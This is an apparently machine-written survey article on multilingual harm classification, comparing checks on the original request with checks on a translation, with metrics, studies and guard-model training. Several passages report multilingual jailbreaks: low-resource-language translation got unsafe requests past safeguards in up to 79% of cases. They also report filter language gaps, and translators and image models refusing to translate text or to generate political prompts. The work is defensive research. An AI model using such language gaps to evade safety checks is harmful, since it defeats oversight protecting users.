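# Source-Language Safety Classification: Checking Requests for Harm in the Language They Were Written In

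## Safety checks in systems that handle several languages

Source-language safety classification means running a harm classifier on a user's text in its original language, before the system translates the text or generates an answer. A harm classifier is a model that assigns a text a harm score or a label such as safe or unsafe. Chatbots and translation services built on large language models use these classifiers to decide whether to go ahead with a request. The phrase is descriptive rather than an established term, and researchers work on the subject under names such as multilingual moderation, multilingual guard models and cross-lingual toxicity detection. A difficulty common to all this work is that the request, the tools that check it and the answer may each involve a different language.

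### The path of a request

Suppose a woman in Porto asks an assistant, in Portuguese, how to kill the aphids on her roses. She asks for the answer in German so she can pass it on to a German neighbour. Her message is the source text, x, and Portuguese is the source language, S. Some systems first translate the request, usually into English, which gives a second text, m(x). Others skip this step because their model takes Portuguese directly. The model then generates the output, y, in the output language, T. Here T is German, and y is a few sentences about spraying the leaves with soapy water.

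A harm classifier can run at four points along this path. The letter f denotes a classifier that checks requests, and g denotes one that checks the system's output.

| Place | Name | What the classifier receives | Language in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | source-language check | the request as the user wrote it | Portuguese |
| f(m(x)) | translated check | a translation of the request | English |
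| g(y) | output check | the answer alone | German |
| g(x, y) | joint check | the request and the answer together | Portuguese and German |

Many classifiers in use today are guard models, which are built on a language model and screen requests or answers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an f(x) guard with training data in 46 languages. The guard classifies each request before the assistant generates anything, so the operator can block the request, log it, or send it for further review. Because such a guard is separate from the assistant, developers can update and calibrate it without retraining the assistant. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares f(x) with f(m(x)) by evaluating its guard on requests in ten African languages and on their English translations.

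The joint check exists because an answer can be ambiguous without the request. For example, "Spray until nothing moves" is sound advice about aphids but alarming in most other contexts. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, therefore give their classifier the request as context and have it score only the answer. They also found that this arrangement can fail. They built matched pairs, each with a safe and a harmful answer to the same request, and a guard with conventional training data got only 13.9% of the pairs right. It had learned to classify the request and largely ignore the answer. A second round of training on contrasting answers partly corrected this.

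Operators can place guards on both a model's input and its output, and according to Lenin and colleagues, most production deployments now do. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes one commercial filtering service, which evaluates the input first. If a filter triggers, the user receives a preset message and the service discards the model's generation. Otherwise the service also filters the model's answer and may pass it on, replace it or mask parts of it. In the roses example, one filter has to handle Portuguese and another German.

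### How to score a classifier

A classifier's quality depends on how many harmful texts it lets through and how many harmless texts it flags. The following invented counts show what a classifier might do with 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or about 0.71.

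Precision and F1 depend on how common harm is in the test set, while recall and the false positive rate do not. If only 20 of the 1,000 requests are harmful, the same classifier flags 16 harmful requests and 49 harmless ones, so its precision drops to about 25%. F1 scores are therefore hard to compare across test sets with different shares of harmful text, which can distort comparisons between languages when each has its own test set.

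Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which a text is flagged. AUC does not depend on that threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and AUC is the share in which the harmful text scores higher. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and anything below 0.5 means the classifier tends to score harmless texts above harmful ones.

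Recall alone is a poor measure of a classifier, because one that flagged everything would score 100%. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) notes that an assistant that refused everything would rank first if only refusals of harmful requests counted, so the company's safety index also counts answers to harmless requests of the same type. The hard cases for classifiers are harmless texts that share vocabulary with harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that words for weapons, fraud or self-harm also appear in journalism, legal work and victim support. Similarly, the Portuguese verb *matar* (to kill) appears in questions about aphids. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the smaller version of HaloGuard had a false positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful requests, a recall of about 90%.

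A high-resource language has a lot of digital text on which developers can train models, and a low-resource language has little. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) counts English, Mandarin and Spanish in the first group and thousands of languages in the second. Javanese counts as low-resource even though it has roughly 80 million speakers. Code-mixing is the use of two or more languages within one message, as when a Portuguese speaker in Berlin uses German words in a Portuguese sentence.

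### Why check the original text

A source-language check classifies the text the user wrote, so it avoids errors introduced by machine translation. These errors can remove the signs of harm that a classifier is meant to detect. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) had native speakers examine translations of harmful English test requests. One Bengali translation changed illegal drugs to medicine, and another changed hot-wiring a car to heating it. Safety checks that use translation usually translate into English instead, but a similar error would still give the classifier a harmless text in place of a harmful one. Translation errors can also make a text look more harmful than it is. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* gives the example of a Chinese word whose literal translation is an obscenity but which Chinese speakers also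 use to praise exceptional talent. Whether the benefits of translation outweigh these errors is an empirical question.

The second advantage is that a classifier can check x before the model generates anything, so there is no harmful answer to contain. This also saves money, because when the input filter blocks a request, AWS charges for the filter's evaluation but not for the model's generation. Checking early matters more when the assistant can act as well as write, because a harmful request may then trigger actions in other systems.

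A verdict on the request x also applies to every output language. The question about aphids is harmless whether the answer is in German, Finnish or Thai, so an operator who offers answers in thirty languages does not need thirty classifiers to check it. But this holds only for harm that is visible in the request. Lenin and colleagues describe a harmless question about the toxicity of pesticides whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, into instructions for synthesis, which no classifier at x could have detected in any language.

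All of this assumes that the classifier understands S. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* warns that the service's filters are "ineffective" in languages outside its lists. In the standard tier, AWS has tuned and tested the content filters for Portuguese and German, but has only tested them for Swahili and Javanese. The older classic tier covers only English, French and Spanish, so it would cover neither language in the example of the woman in Porto. Coverage also varies by type of filter. Hausa and Zulu are on the standard tier's list for denied topics (subjects that a customer has chosen to block) but not on its list for content filters.

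Guard models differ just as widely in the number of languages their developers claim. *FanarGuard* (2025) gives 8 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 and 17 for the academic model PolyGuard, while *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives 119 for Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team. The latter paper adds that the multilingual training data relies substantially on machine translations of English safety data. Developers list the languages they intend a model to handle, but its accuracy can vary a good deal among them.

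### How the language of a request changes what models do

Concern about the source language grew out of research on assistants, before most of today's guard models existed. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English requests into low-resource languages. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%, while the rates were much lower for languages with more resources. Deng and colleagues found in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) that unsafe answers became more common as the amount of available data in a language fell. The differences between languages largely disappeared when the researchers added instructions designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. Governments have since studied the question too. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026)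 cites a joint test, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages.

These results suggest a simple rule, that safety declines with resource level. In May 2026 Zhang and colleagues put the rule to a more careful test. Their complaint about earlier work was that a raw rate of unsafe answers lumps several causes together. A model may be weak in general, the request may be hard in any language, the language may be difficult for models across the board, or something may go wrong with one particular request in one particular language. To pull these apart they turned to item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing that separates the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. The pupils here are language models, and a correct answer is a safe one. The probability of a safe answer is

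P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Four of the quantities carry the argument:

- θ is the model's general robustness, whatever the language.
- β is the hardness of the request, which the researchers estimate from its English version.
- γ is the difficulty that a language adds to all requests alike.
- τ is the difficulty left over for one request in one language after the other terms have done their work.

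The remaining two are δ, which raises or lowers a model's robustness in a given language, and α, which measures how sharply a request separates robust models from weak ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are zero by definition. For example, if α is 1 and a model's robustness exceeds the hardness of a request by 2, the model gives a safe answer in English with probability 0.88. If the same request has a τ of 2 in Swahili, and nothing else differs, the probability falls to 0.5.

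A language in which every request has a high τ looks the same as a language with a high γ. To separate the two, the researchers chose 40 requests that behaved similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero, which gives the scale a fixed point. In simulations, this selection method worked well unless the true gaps were very common and all in the same direction.

Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model configurations from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek) on MultiJail, a test set by Deng and colleagues with 315 requests in each of ten languages. Each configuration answered every request ten times, producing about 1.9 million responses in total. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. Two of the study's authors checked 300 of them and agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdicts 93% and 97% of the time.

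The least safe language varied by model. GPT models often had their highest rate of unsafe answers in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier work on low-resource languages would suggest. But English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

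The count of 22 overstates the amount of independent evidence, because the 61 configurations come from only 16 models. A configuration is one model at one setting of its randomness controls. Most of the models are small or fast versions older than today's flagships. With one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of the 16. However, the pattern also appeared on a second test set, in 22 of 53 configurations. This time, the 22 included eight GPT configurations and eight fewer from Grok.

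Incomprehension alone does not explain why Grok gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages such as Javanese and Bengali. Zhang and colleagues found that only 2.2% of the answers showed incomprehension, and after they corrected for this, Grok still did at least six percentage points worse in English than in any of the three low-resource languages. They have no explanation of the mechanism.

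Low-resource languages stand out in τ. Excluding the 40 fixed requests, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English even after allowing for the general difficulty of the language, and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was between 17% and 27%. Translation quality accounts for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a handful of bad mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. In predicting whether an answer would be safe, the full model reached an AUC of 0.940, compared with 0.888 without τ and 0.531, barely above chance, for a prediction from each language's average rate. The language of a request therefore matters, but knowing only the language is of little help in predicting how a given model will respond to a given request.

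Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, compared ten models across 79 languages. Among requests the models had handled safely in English, mean rates of unsafe answers in the low-resource languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Poor translations may explain part of the differences between language families. These results conflict less with the English reversal than they might seem to, because the rates exclude every request on which the model had already failed in English.

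Both studies measure how assistants themselves behave, and neither tests a separate classifier at x. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* observes that an assistant and a classifier must each recognise harm in the language of the input. But a guard model has its own training data and its own gaps, so Grok's weakness in English is no evidence that a guard in front of it would be weak in English too. Tests of commercial models can also make it hard to separate the model's behaviour from the effect of a filter. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their providers' interfaces, where the providers' filters may contribute to the result, and runs open models locally without a safety classifier. In the Grok audit by Zhang and colleagues, which covered four languages, the interface blocked 1,073 of 201,600 requests, too few to account for the gap between English and the others.

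## Checking the original text or an English translation

An operator whose classifier works well in English but badly in Javanese can translate Javanese requests into English and classify the translations. Whether this helps depends on how much evidence of harm is lost in translation and how much more accurate classification is in English than in the source language. Operators seldom know either figure for the languages their users write in.

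### What translation loses and what English gains

A classifier that reads only the translation m(x) cannot distinguish two source texts that have the same translation. If a slang word for a drug and the ordinary word for medicine are both translated as "medicine", both requests get the same score, and further training on English text will not change that. More generally, the data-processing inequality implies that m(x) carries at most as much information about whether a request is harmful as x does, so the best possible classifier for x is at least as good as the best possible classifier for m(x). In practice, developers don't have the best possible classifier, and they have far more labelled examples of harm in English than in most languages, so a translation that loses a little information may still be easier to classify than the original.

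Let p be the share of harmful requests whose harm survives translation, and r the classifier's recall on those requests. Checking the English translation then has a recall of roughly p × r. With p = 0.90 and r = 0.92, that is about 83%, which is better than a source-language check with a recall of 75% but worse than one with 88%. (The classifier will also flag some of the requests that lost their harm, at about its false positive rate. If that rate is 5%, recall rises by half a percentage point.) If the source-language check has recall s, the two approaches break even at p = s / r, which is 82% when s is 75% and 96% when s is 88%. If s is higher than r, translating first lowers recall even when all the harm survives translation.

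The 90% figure can be compared with an audit in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) of 296 harmful English requests that language models had translated into lower-resource languages. Harmful intent survived in 93.6% to 100% of them, depending on the language. With r still at 0.92, that range gives a recall of 86% to 92%, so translation would have lower recall than the 88% check at the bottom of the range and higher recall at the top. However, these translations were from English rather than into it, and the test requests were plainly worded. Slang, misspellings and code-mixing would probably lower the survival rate.

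A classifier's score on an English benchmark may not be a good value for r, because r refers to translated text. *AfriGuard* machine-translated English requests into ten African languages and had native speakers correct them. The difference between a model's scores on the two versions is roughly what a flawless translation back into English would recover, which makes it an estimate of the most that translation could gain. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was about 15 percentage points, and models that were better at recognising unsafe requests often had larger gaps. A small Qwen model with extra training on African languages did slightly better on the African versions than on the English ones, so it had nothing to gain from translation.

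The recall of the source-language check varies just as much. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages. The more capable systems were better at separating harmful from harmless texts in nine languages, but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. Where the source-language check is near chance, checking even a poor translation could be an improvement.

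Translation can also make a harmless text look harmful. In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker who had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer on Facebook, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017) cites a report in the newspaper Haaretz that Facebook's software had translated the greeting as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The police confirmed that they had mistakenly arrested the man on suspicion of incitement and then released him, but they would not confirm or deny Haaretz's account of the translation. *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (Magid, 2017) adds that the colloquial Arabic greeting differs by one letter from the phrase for "hurt them". Haaretz also reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post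 before the arrest. The officers were in the position of a classifier that reads m(x), and they discovered the error only when they questioned the man.

Translation errors that make harmless requests look harmful add up even when they are rare, because most requests are harmless. Suppose translation does this to 2% of harmless requests, and the English classifier flags 92% of those and 5% of the rest. The false positive rate rises from 5% to 6.7%, so among 900 harmless requests, the check would flag about 61 instead of 45.

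### A comparison in seventeen languages

In *Translate, then Detect*, Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) tested the two approaches on abusive and hateful comments in 17 languages. They used ten datasets of comments written and labelled by people, with 500 (Hebrew) to 21,000 (Brazilian Portuguese) examples per language. Eight of their classifiers were small open-source models that detect toxic language. The translators were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, a version of that Llama model they had fine-tuned for translation, and NLLB, a dedicated translation model. Combining these gave 27 pipelines, some with a translation step and some without. The main measure was AUC.

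The researchers separated two situations. In the first, the classifier was trained on the training portion of the dataset that supplies the test comments, so its training data reflects the same platform, slang and annotators' idea of abuse. In the second, which is more common, no such classifier exists for the language, and the operator has to use one trained on other data. The table gives the AUC of the best pipeline of each kind in the eleven languages where at least one pipeline did better than chance.

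| Language | Translated into English | Untranslated, other training data | Untranslated, matching training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.99 | – | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Spanish | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Russian | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Levantine Arabic | 0.89 | 0.92 | – |
| French | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Italian | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Ukrainian | 0.85 | 0.64 | – |
| German | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
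| Portuguese | 0.79 | 0.69 | – |
| Thai | 0.67 | 0.57 | – |

Translating the text into English before classifying it did better in 13 of 16 languages than using source-language classifiers trained on non-matching data. Against classifiers trained on matching data, translation did better in only three of seven languages (Amharic, German and Turkish), although the scores for French and Italian were equal to two decimal places. Translation seems to help mainly by letting the operator use a better-trained classifier, and most of the benefit disappears once a well-matched classifier exists for the source language.

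Four of translation's 13 wins tell us little because they come from a group of six languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) in which even the best pipelines scored between 0.38 and 0.49, worse than chance. Five of the six share one dataset, a collection of comments in Indian languages, so its labels may not match what the classifiers had learned to look for. Leaving out all six languages improves translation's record to nine wins out of ten, with an average gain of about 0.1 across the ten. But all ten remaining languages have a lot of text on the web. The only usable evidence for low-resource languages is from Amharic, where there was no classifier with other training data to compare.

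Bell and colleagues also examined when translation helps most, by comparing a fixed English classifier on translated comments with a fixed multilingual classifier on the untranslated ones. They measured each language's resources by its number of documents in a large web collection. With all four translators they tested, translation helped more in languages with more resources. It also helped more when the translation was better, as scored by an automatic model. Both factors mattered more for NLLB than for the language models. On this evidence, translation helps least in the languages where operators are least likely to have a good classifier of their own, and the researchers warn that it could widen the gap between languages. The trend is less secure than it looks, though, because the low-resource languages are mostly ones in which no pipeline beat chance.

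### How far the result carries

The researchers picked the best pipelines after seeing the results, which favours translation. Four of the eight classifiers can read English, and each could be paired with any of five translators, so there were up to 20 translated pipelines to choose from in each language. Thai had only one untranslated classifier. An operator with no labelled Thai comments could not know which of the 20 to choose. The best pipeline used GPT-4o as the translator for nine languages and one of the two Llama versions for the other eight, and never used NLLB.

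Bell and colleagues partly met this objection by using the same multilingual classifier with and without translation. Translating first still worked better in 12 of 16 languages, although they again used the best translator available. This is probably their most useful result for an operator, because it suggests that even a classifier built for many languages may classify English more accurately than the user's language.

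The training data also favored translation. The Spanish, French, Italian and Turkish comments come from a series of datasets by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. In all four languages, the best translation pipeline used toxic-bert, an English classifier trained on Jigsaw comments, so the translated test comments resembled its training data. The untranslated competitor was also trained on Jigsaw data in French, Italian and Turkish, so the unfair advantage is clearest in Spanish, where translation gained only 0.03. Few operators will find an English classifier whose training data so closely resembles their users' messages.

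AUC does not depend on a threshold, but an operator has to choose one, usually based on English text. Translated comments may score systematically higher or lower than comments written in English, and the same threshold would then produce more false alarms or more misses than the operator expected.

Findings about toxic comments may not apply to requests for dangerous help. A comment is often toxic because of a slur or its tone, and as Bell and colleagues point out, slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in another language. The harm in a request for help with a crime depends more on the intended act and its target. These may survive translation better, as the audit of the 296 requests suggests. But a single mistranslated noun can hide the harm, as with the Bengali translation that turned illegal drugs into medicine. So the figure of 13 out of 16 could be too high or too low for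 requests.

The classifiers in the study are also older and smaller than current guard models. Guards that check the original text have since improved, so translating first now has to beat a stronger alternative. In *CultureGuard* (2025), a guard with multilingual training data averaged 81.69 across languages, while an English-trained guard built on the same base model averaged 64.22.

The age of the models tested also matters for the comparison with language-model judges. Bell and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B label comments as toxic or not toxic, both in the original language and in translation. They measured accuracy because the judge gives only a label and AUC needs a score. The judge did better on the translation in six of seven lower-resource languages, and a traditional classifier applied to translated comments also beat the judges in six of seven. But this was only one small model.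 *AfriGuard* found that general-purpose language models were better than specialised guards at separating safe from unsafe requests in African languages. The best open model, which had 9 billion parameters and was adapted to African languages, reached an average F1 of 90.6% without any translation. Llama's difficulties reflect the limited language ability of small general models at the time more than a weakness of judges as a method.

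### When the translator refuses

Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, and some models also decline to translate harmful text. Bell and colleagues noticed that Llama 3.1 sometimes refused when asked only to translate. According to an automatic detector, refusals were most common in Thai, with rates of no more than a few per cent in eight other languages and a fraction of one per cent in the remaining eight.

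Even a low refusal rate can matter, because the texts a translator refuses are disproportionately the ones the classifier is meant to flag. If the system passes on the refusal as the translation, the classifier receives a harmless English sentence. In the earlier example, if the translator refuses 5% of the harmful requests whose harm would otherwise have survived translation, p falls from 0.90 to 0.855 and recall drops from 83% to 79%.

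An operator could instead treat every refusal to translate as a sign of harm. *CultureGuard* does something similar in its evaluation, recording a model's verdict as unsafe when the model refuses on safety grounds to classify a text. This recovers the lost recall, but it also adds the translator's false positives. A news report about a murder might fail the check because the translator refused to translate it.

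Fine-tuning the translator is another option. After Bell and colleagues trained Llama on translation examples, its refusals fell in every language. Human annotators checked a sample of the texts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the fine-tuned model had translated all of them. AUC improved in 11 of 17 languages, mostly high-resource ones. The check also showed that the refusal detector was sometimes unreliable. In Levantine Arabic, only 40% of the refusals it had flagged were real.

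### A guard with its own translator

*X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) presents a complete system that checks non-English text in English translation. It was tested on chatbot answers, which are closer to the material that guard models handle than social media comments are. The system first detects the language of a text and, if it isn't English, sends it to a translation model. The guard, a language model with 3 billion parameters, then writes a short assessment of the English text, labels it safe or unsafe, and names the type of any harm.

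The researchers suspected that ordinary translation models had seen little harmful text in training and would translate it badly. They used Google's translation service to translate about 39,000 English responses to safety-test prompts into 132 languages. They then trained mBART-50, a model that can already translate about 50 languages into English, to translate a million of these texts back into English. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, rose from 22.6 to 39.7 in languages it had covered before and from 3.6 to a still low 19.1 in new ones.

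Upadhayay and Behzadan trained the guard on about 100,000 texts labelled by a jury of other models. A text counted as unsafe if at least two jurors labelled it unsafe. The guard was trained first on the jury's written assessments, and then with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels and penalised wrong ones.

The guard was right 97.2% of the time on English text and 70.4% of the time across the 132 languages. Upadhayay and Behzadan made the multilingual test by translating 500 English responses, and the guard always read English, so most of the 27-point difference must come from translation. Some of the errors may have arisen when Google's service translated the responses out of English, and the rest when mBART translated them back. Upadhayay and Behzadan traced low scores in several languages to specific translation failures. They also suspect that using one small translator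 for so many languages made it worse at all of them.

They compared X-Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, which reads the original text directly, in seven languages that Meta's model officially supports.

| Language | X-Guard, translated (accuracy) | Llama Guard 3 8B, untranslated (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 85.0% | 72.8% |
| German | 82.8% | 79.0% |
| Portuguese | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| Thai | 81.0% | 75.0% |
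| Italian | 73.1% | 80.4% |
| Spanish | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| French | 70.4% | 87.2% |

X-Guard scored higher than Llama Guard 3 8B in four languages and lower in three, averaging 77.8% against 79.3%. In English, which needed no translation, X-Guard had led by 97.2% to 92.4%. It had the better classifier but lost that advantage in translation, so the trade-off in the arithmetic above also appears in a working system. The test labels came from the same kind of jury that had labelled X-Guard's training data, which if anything tilted the comparison in its favour. Even with its translator included, X-Guard is less than half the size of Llama Guard 3 8B.

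The pattern across languages does not fit the trend that Bell and colleagues found. X-Guard lost in French and Spanish but won in Hindi and Thai, which have far less text available. The amount of text available in a language is evidently a poor guide to how well a particular translator works in it, so an operator would have to test the actual translator in each language.

X-Guard did better with code-mixing. On 100 messages that combined questions in several languages, half of them unsafe, it classified 83% correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3 8B. The system detects such messages and translates their parts separately. Upadhayay and Behzadan nevertheless describe X-Guard as a proof of concept that needs more training and calibration before production use. They say their machine-translated training data limits how well it handles slang and culture-specific harm.

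### Image generators that rewrite requests

Some systems translate a request for reasons largely unrelated to safety. In many commercial image generators, a language model expands the user's short prompt into a detailed description for the image model. A text filter can run before or after this step, and the text it checks may be quite different in each case.

Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, studied how three systems rewrite prompts. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday scenes, translated them into 14 more languages, and added a country or region, as in "a living room in Italy" in Italian. Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever the original language. OpenAI's GPT-Image 1.5 returned 52.6% of revised prompts in languages other than English, and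 the share ranged from none to all depending on the topic and on the combination of language and country. A filter placed after the rewriting step would therefore need to handle only English in the first two systems but many languages in the third.

Rewriting a prompt also changes the request. When the researchers requested an opposition politician in Australia, DALL-E 3's revised prompt described a generic politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. The revision added the koala and dropped the word "opposition". A filter that checked only this version could not detect that the user had asked for an opposition politician.

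Sometimes the change is deliberate. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrites prompts partly to make them comply with the company's rules, for example by removing the names of public figures. Rewriting can therefore make a prompt that breaks the rules acceptable. The card separately lists classifiers that screen messages between users and ChatGPT, which suggests that the user's own words are also checked. But OpenAI notes that safeguards can differ between ChatGPT and the company's interface for developers, which Urman and colleagues used.

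The researchers also recorded which prompts the systems refused. DALL-E 3's refusals were almost all in the politics category. It refused 72% of political prompts about China in simplified Chinese, 66% of those about Taiwan in traditional Chinese, 52% of those about Ukraine in Ukrainian and 50% of those about Russia in Russian, but fewer than 17% of those about English-speaking contexts. These refusals were persistent, as the researchers tried each prompt up to 25 times before giving up. GPT-Image refused no more than 20% of prompts in any category, with no major differences between contexts, and Imagen refused none.

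The study does not show whether DALL-E 3's filters checked the original prompt or its English revision, so the figures do not establish that a source-language check is too strict in Chinese and Russian. If the filters checked the revision, the name of a country or details added during rewriting might have triggered the refusals. The prompts' language and country changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects. English prompts about politics in China, or Chinese prompts about politics in Australia, would help to do so.

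An operator can also check both versions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against the company's policies before it goes to the image model, and a second model that then checks all the text and images the image tool receives. OpenAI gives no results by language for either check.

A chatbot could use the same approach by running a source-language check and a translated check on every request and blocking anything that either one flags. If the source-language check had a recall of 75%, the translated check had a recall of 83%, and their errors were independent, the pair would miss 0.25 × 0.17 of harmful requests, for a recall of about 96%. But a slang word that confuses the classifier is likely to confuse the translator too, so the true recall would be between 83% and 96%. The pair would also have more false positives: with rates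 of 5% and 6.7%, independent checks would together flag about 11% of harmless requests, more than twice as many as the source-language check alone.

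## Training a classifier to read many languages

Most source-language checks also depend on translation, but they use it before training instead of at run time. Developers translate a set of labelled English examples once and train the classifier on the results, so the system doesn't have to translate each request as it arrives. A translation error repeated through the training data can teach the classifier a wrong rule about a whole language, whereas an error at run time affects only one request.

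### From a harm policy to a trained guard

Developers start by choosing a harm policy, a list of what counts as harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* uses 29 harmful policy areas and 17 harmless ones, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The same sentence can be harmful under one policy and safe under another. HaloGuard's developers treat a bare insult as safe because it doesn't ask the assistant for anything, whereas a toxicity detector should flag it. Two classifiers' scores are therefore comparable only if their policies are similar.

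The next step uses labelled English data, often from Aegis 2.0, a collection of about 30,000 conversations that people labelled for safety. *CultureGuard* builds on Aegis 2.0, as do three more of the guards described below, directly or indirectly, so they probably share some blind spots.

The developers then translate the examples or collect conversations in other languages. Translation models tend to turn slang and fragments into polished prose, and a classifier could mistake the change of tone for a sign of harm or safety. HaloGuard's developers therefore had the translation model label the tone of each English request before translating it, and instructed it to keep that tone.

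Filtering removes some of the bad translations. CultureGuard's filter translates each example back into English and drops it if the safety label has changed. For example, "How do I pick a lock?" came back from Hindi as a question about opening the lock, which is safe, so the filter dropped the Hindi version. It kept the French version, which came back intact. During HaloGuard's development, a translation model refused a request in Swahili, and the refusal entered the data as a harmless example. HaloGuard's developers now compare every translation with 16 typical refusals and discard close matches.

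Filters also depend on how well their own models handle the language. HaloGuard's developers used a language model to check that harmful requests stayed harmful after translation. In a trial with Amharic, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that the refusal filter and manual review had found accurate. The developers switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, which leaves less protection against bad translations in languages where translation is already difficult.

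Training then adjusts the model to make the correct label more probable. For a guard that writes its label as text, the usual loss is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the request and y₁, y₂ and so on are the pieces of the correct label. If the label is a single word and the guard gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30. A wrong label reverses the lesson, because training then penalises the guard for the right answer.

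Finally, developers test the guard on data they kept out of training. HaloGuard's developers held out 10% of the data in high-resource languages and up to 70% in the lowest-resource ones. Others leave out entire languages to test whether the guard works in a language with no labelled examples in its training data.

### What a copied label assumes

When developers copy a label from an English request to its translation, they assume that the translation preserves the request's meaning and that the request is equally harmful where people speak the other language. The first assumption is false in the lock example. The second can be false even when the translation is perfect. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany and generally protected speech in the United States, and a question about where to buy cannabis is routine in Canada but concerns a serious offence in Singapore. Taboos also vary between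 countries, and often within one.

Slurs cause two problems when training data is translated from English. If the target language has no equivalent for a slur, the translator may substitute the ordinary name of the group, and the guard then learns from the "unsafe" label to treat that name as a sign of harm. Slurs that exist only in the target language, such as many insults about caste in India, may never appear in the training data because no English sentence translates to them. A filter cannot add these missing examples.

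Some references are of little use for training once translated. A request for a fake Social Security card makes sense in Hindi and its label is still correct, but few people in India would ask for one.

Two groups of researchers used human readers to check whether labels copied from English examples fit the translations. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 50 examples per language in 16 languages. Labels for the English and translated versions agreed closely, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Japanese was lowest at 0.76. However, the same people judged both versions, which makes agreement more likely. They also agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.46, so the labels were in considerable doubt even before they were copied.

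In *MrGuard*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025) checked what happens as examples become more local. A native speaker of each language gave a sentence 2 points if it kept both its label and its meaning, 1 if it kept only its label, and 0 if its label changed.

| Version of the English sentence | Arabic | Chinese | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 1.98 | 1.75 | 1.90 |
| With local references | 1.67 | 1.73 | 1.91 |
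| With local expressions that are hard to translate back | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.75 |

An average of 1.32 is consistent with anywhere from 0% to 34% of labels changing. With only 100 sentences and one reader per language, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that copied labels are most reliable for plain text with few local references. Translation from English mostly produces this kind of text.

### PolyGuard

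PolyGuard's training set has 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. Eleven of them are European (English, German, Dutch, Swedish, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Polish, Czech and Russian), and the other six are Arabic, Hindi, Thai, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Most examples pair a request with an assistant's answer. About 1.47 million examples come from machine translation of WildGuardMix, an English safety dataset. The other 0.43 million come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two collections of real conversations between people and chatbots.

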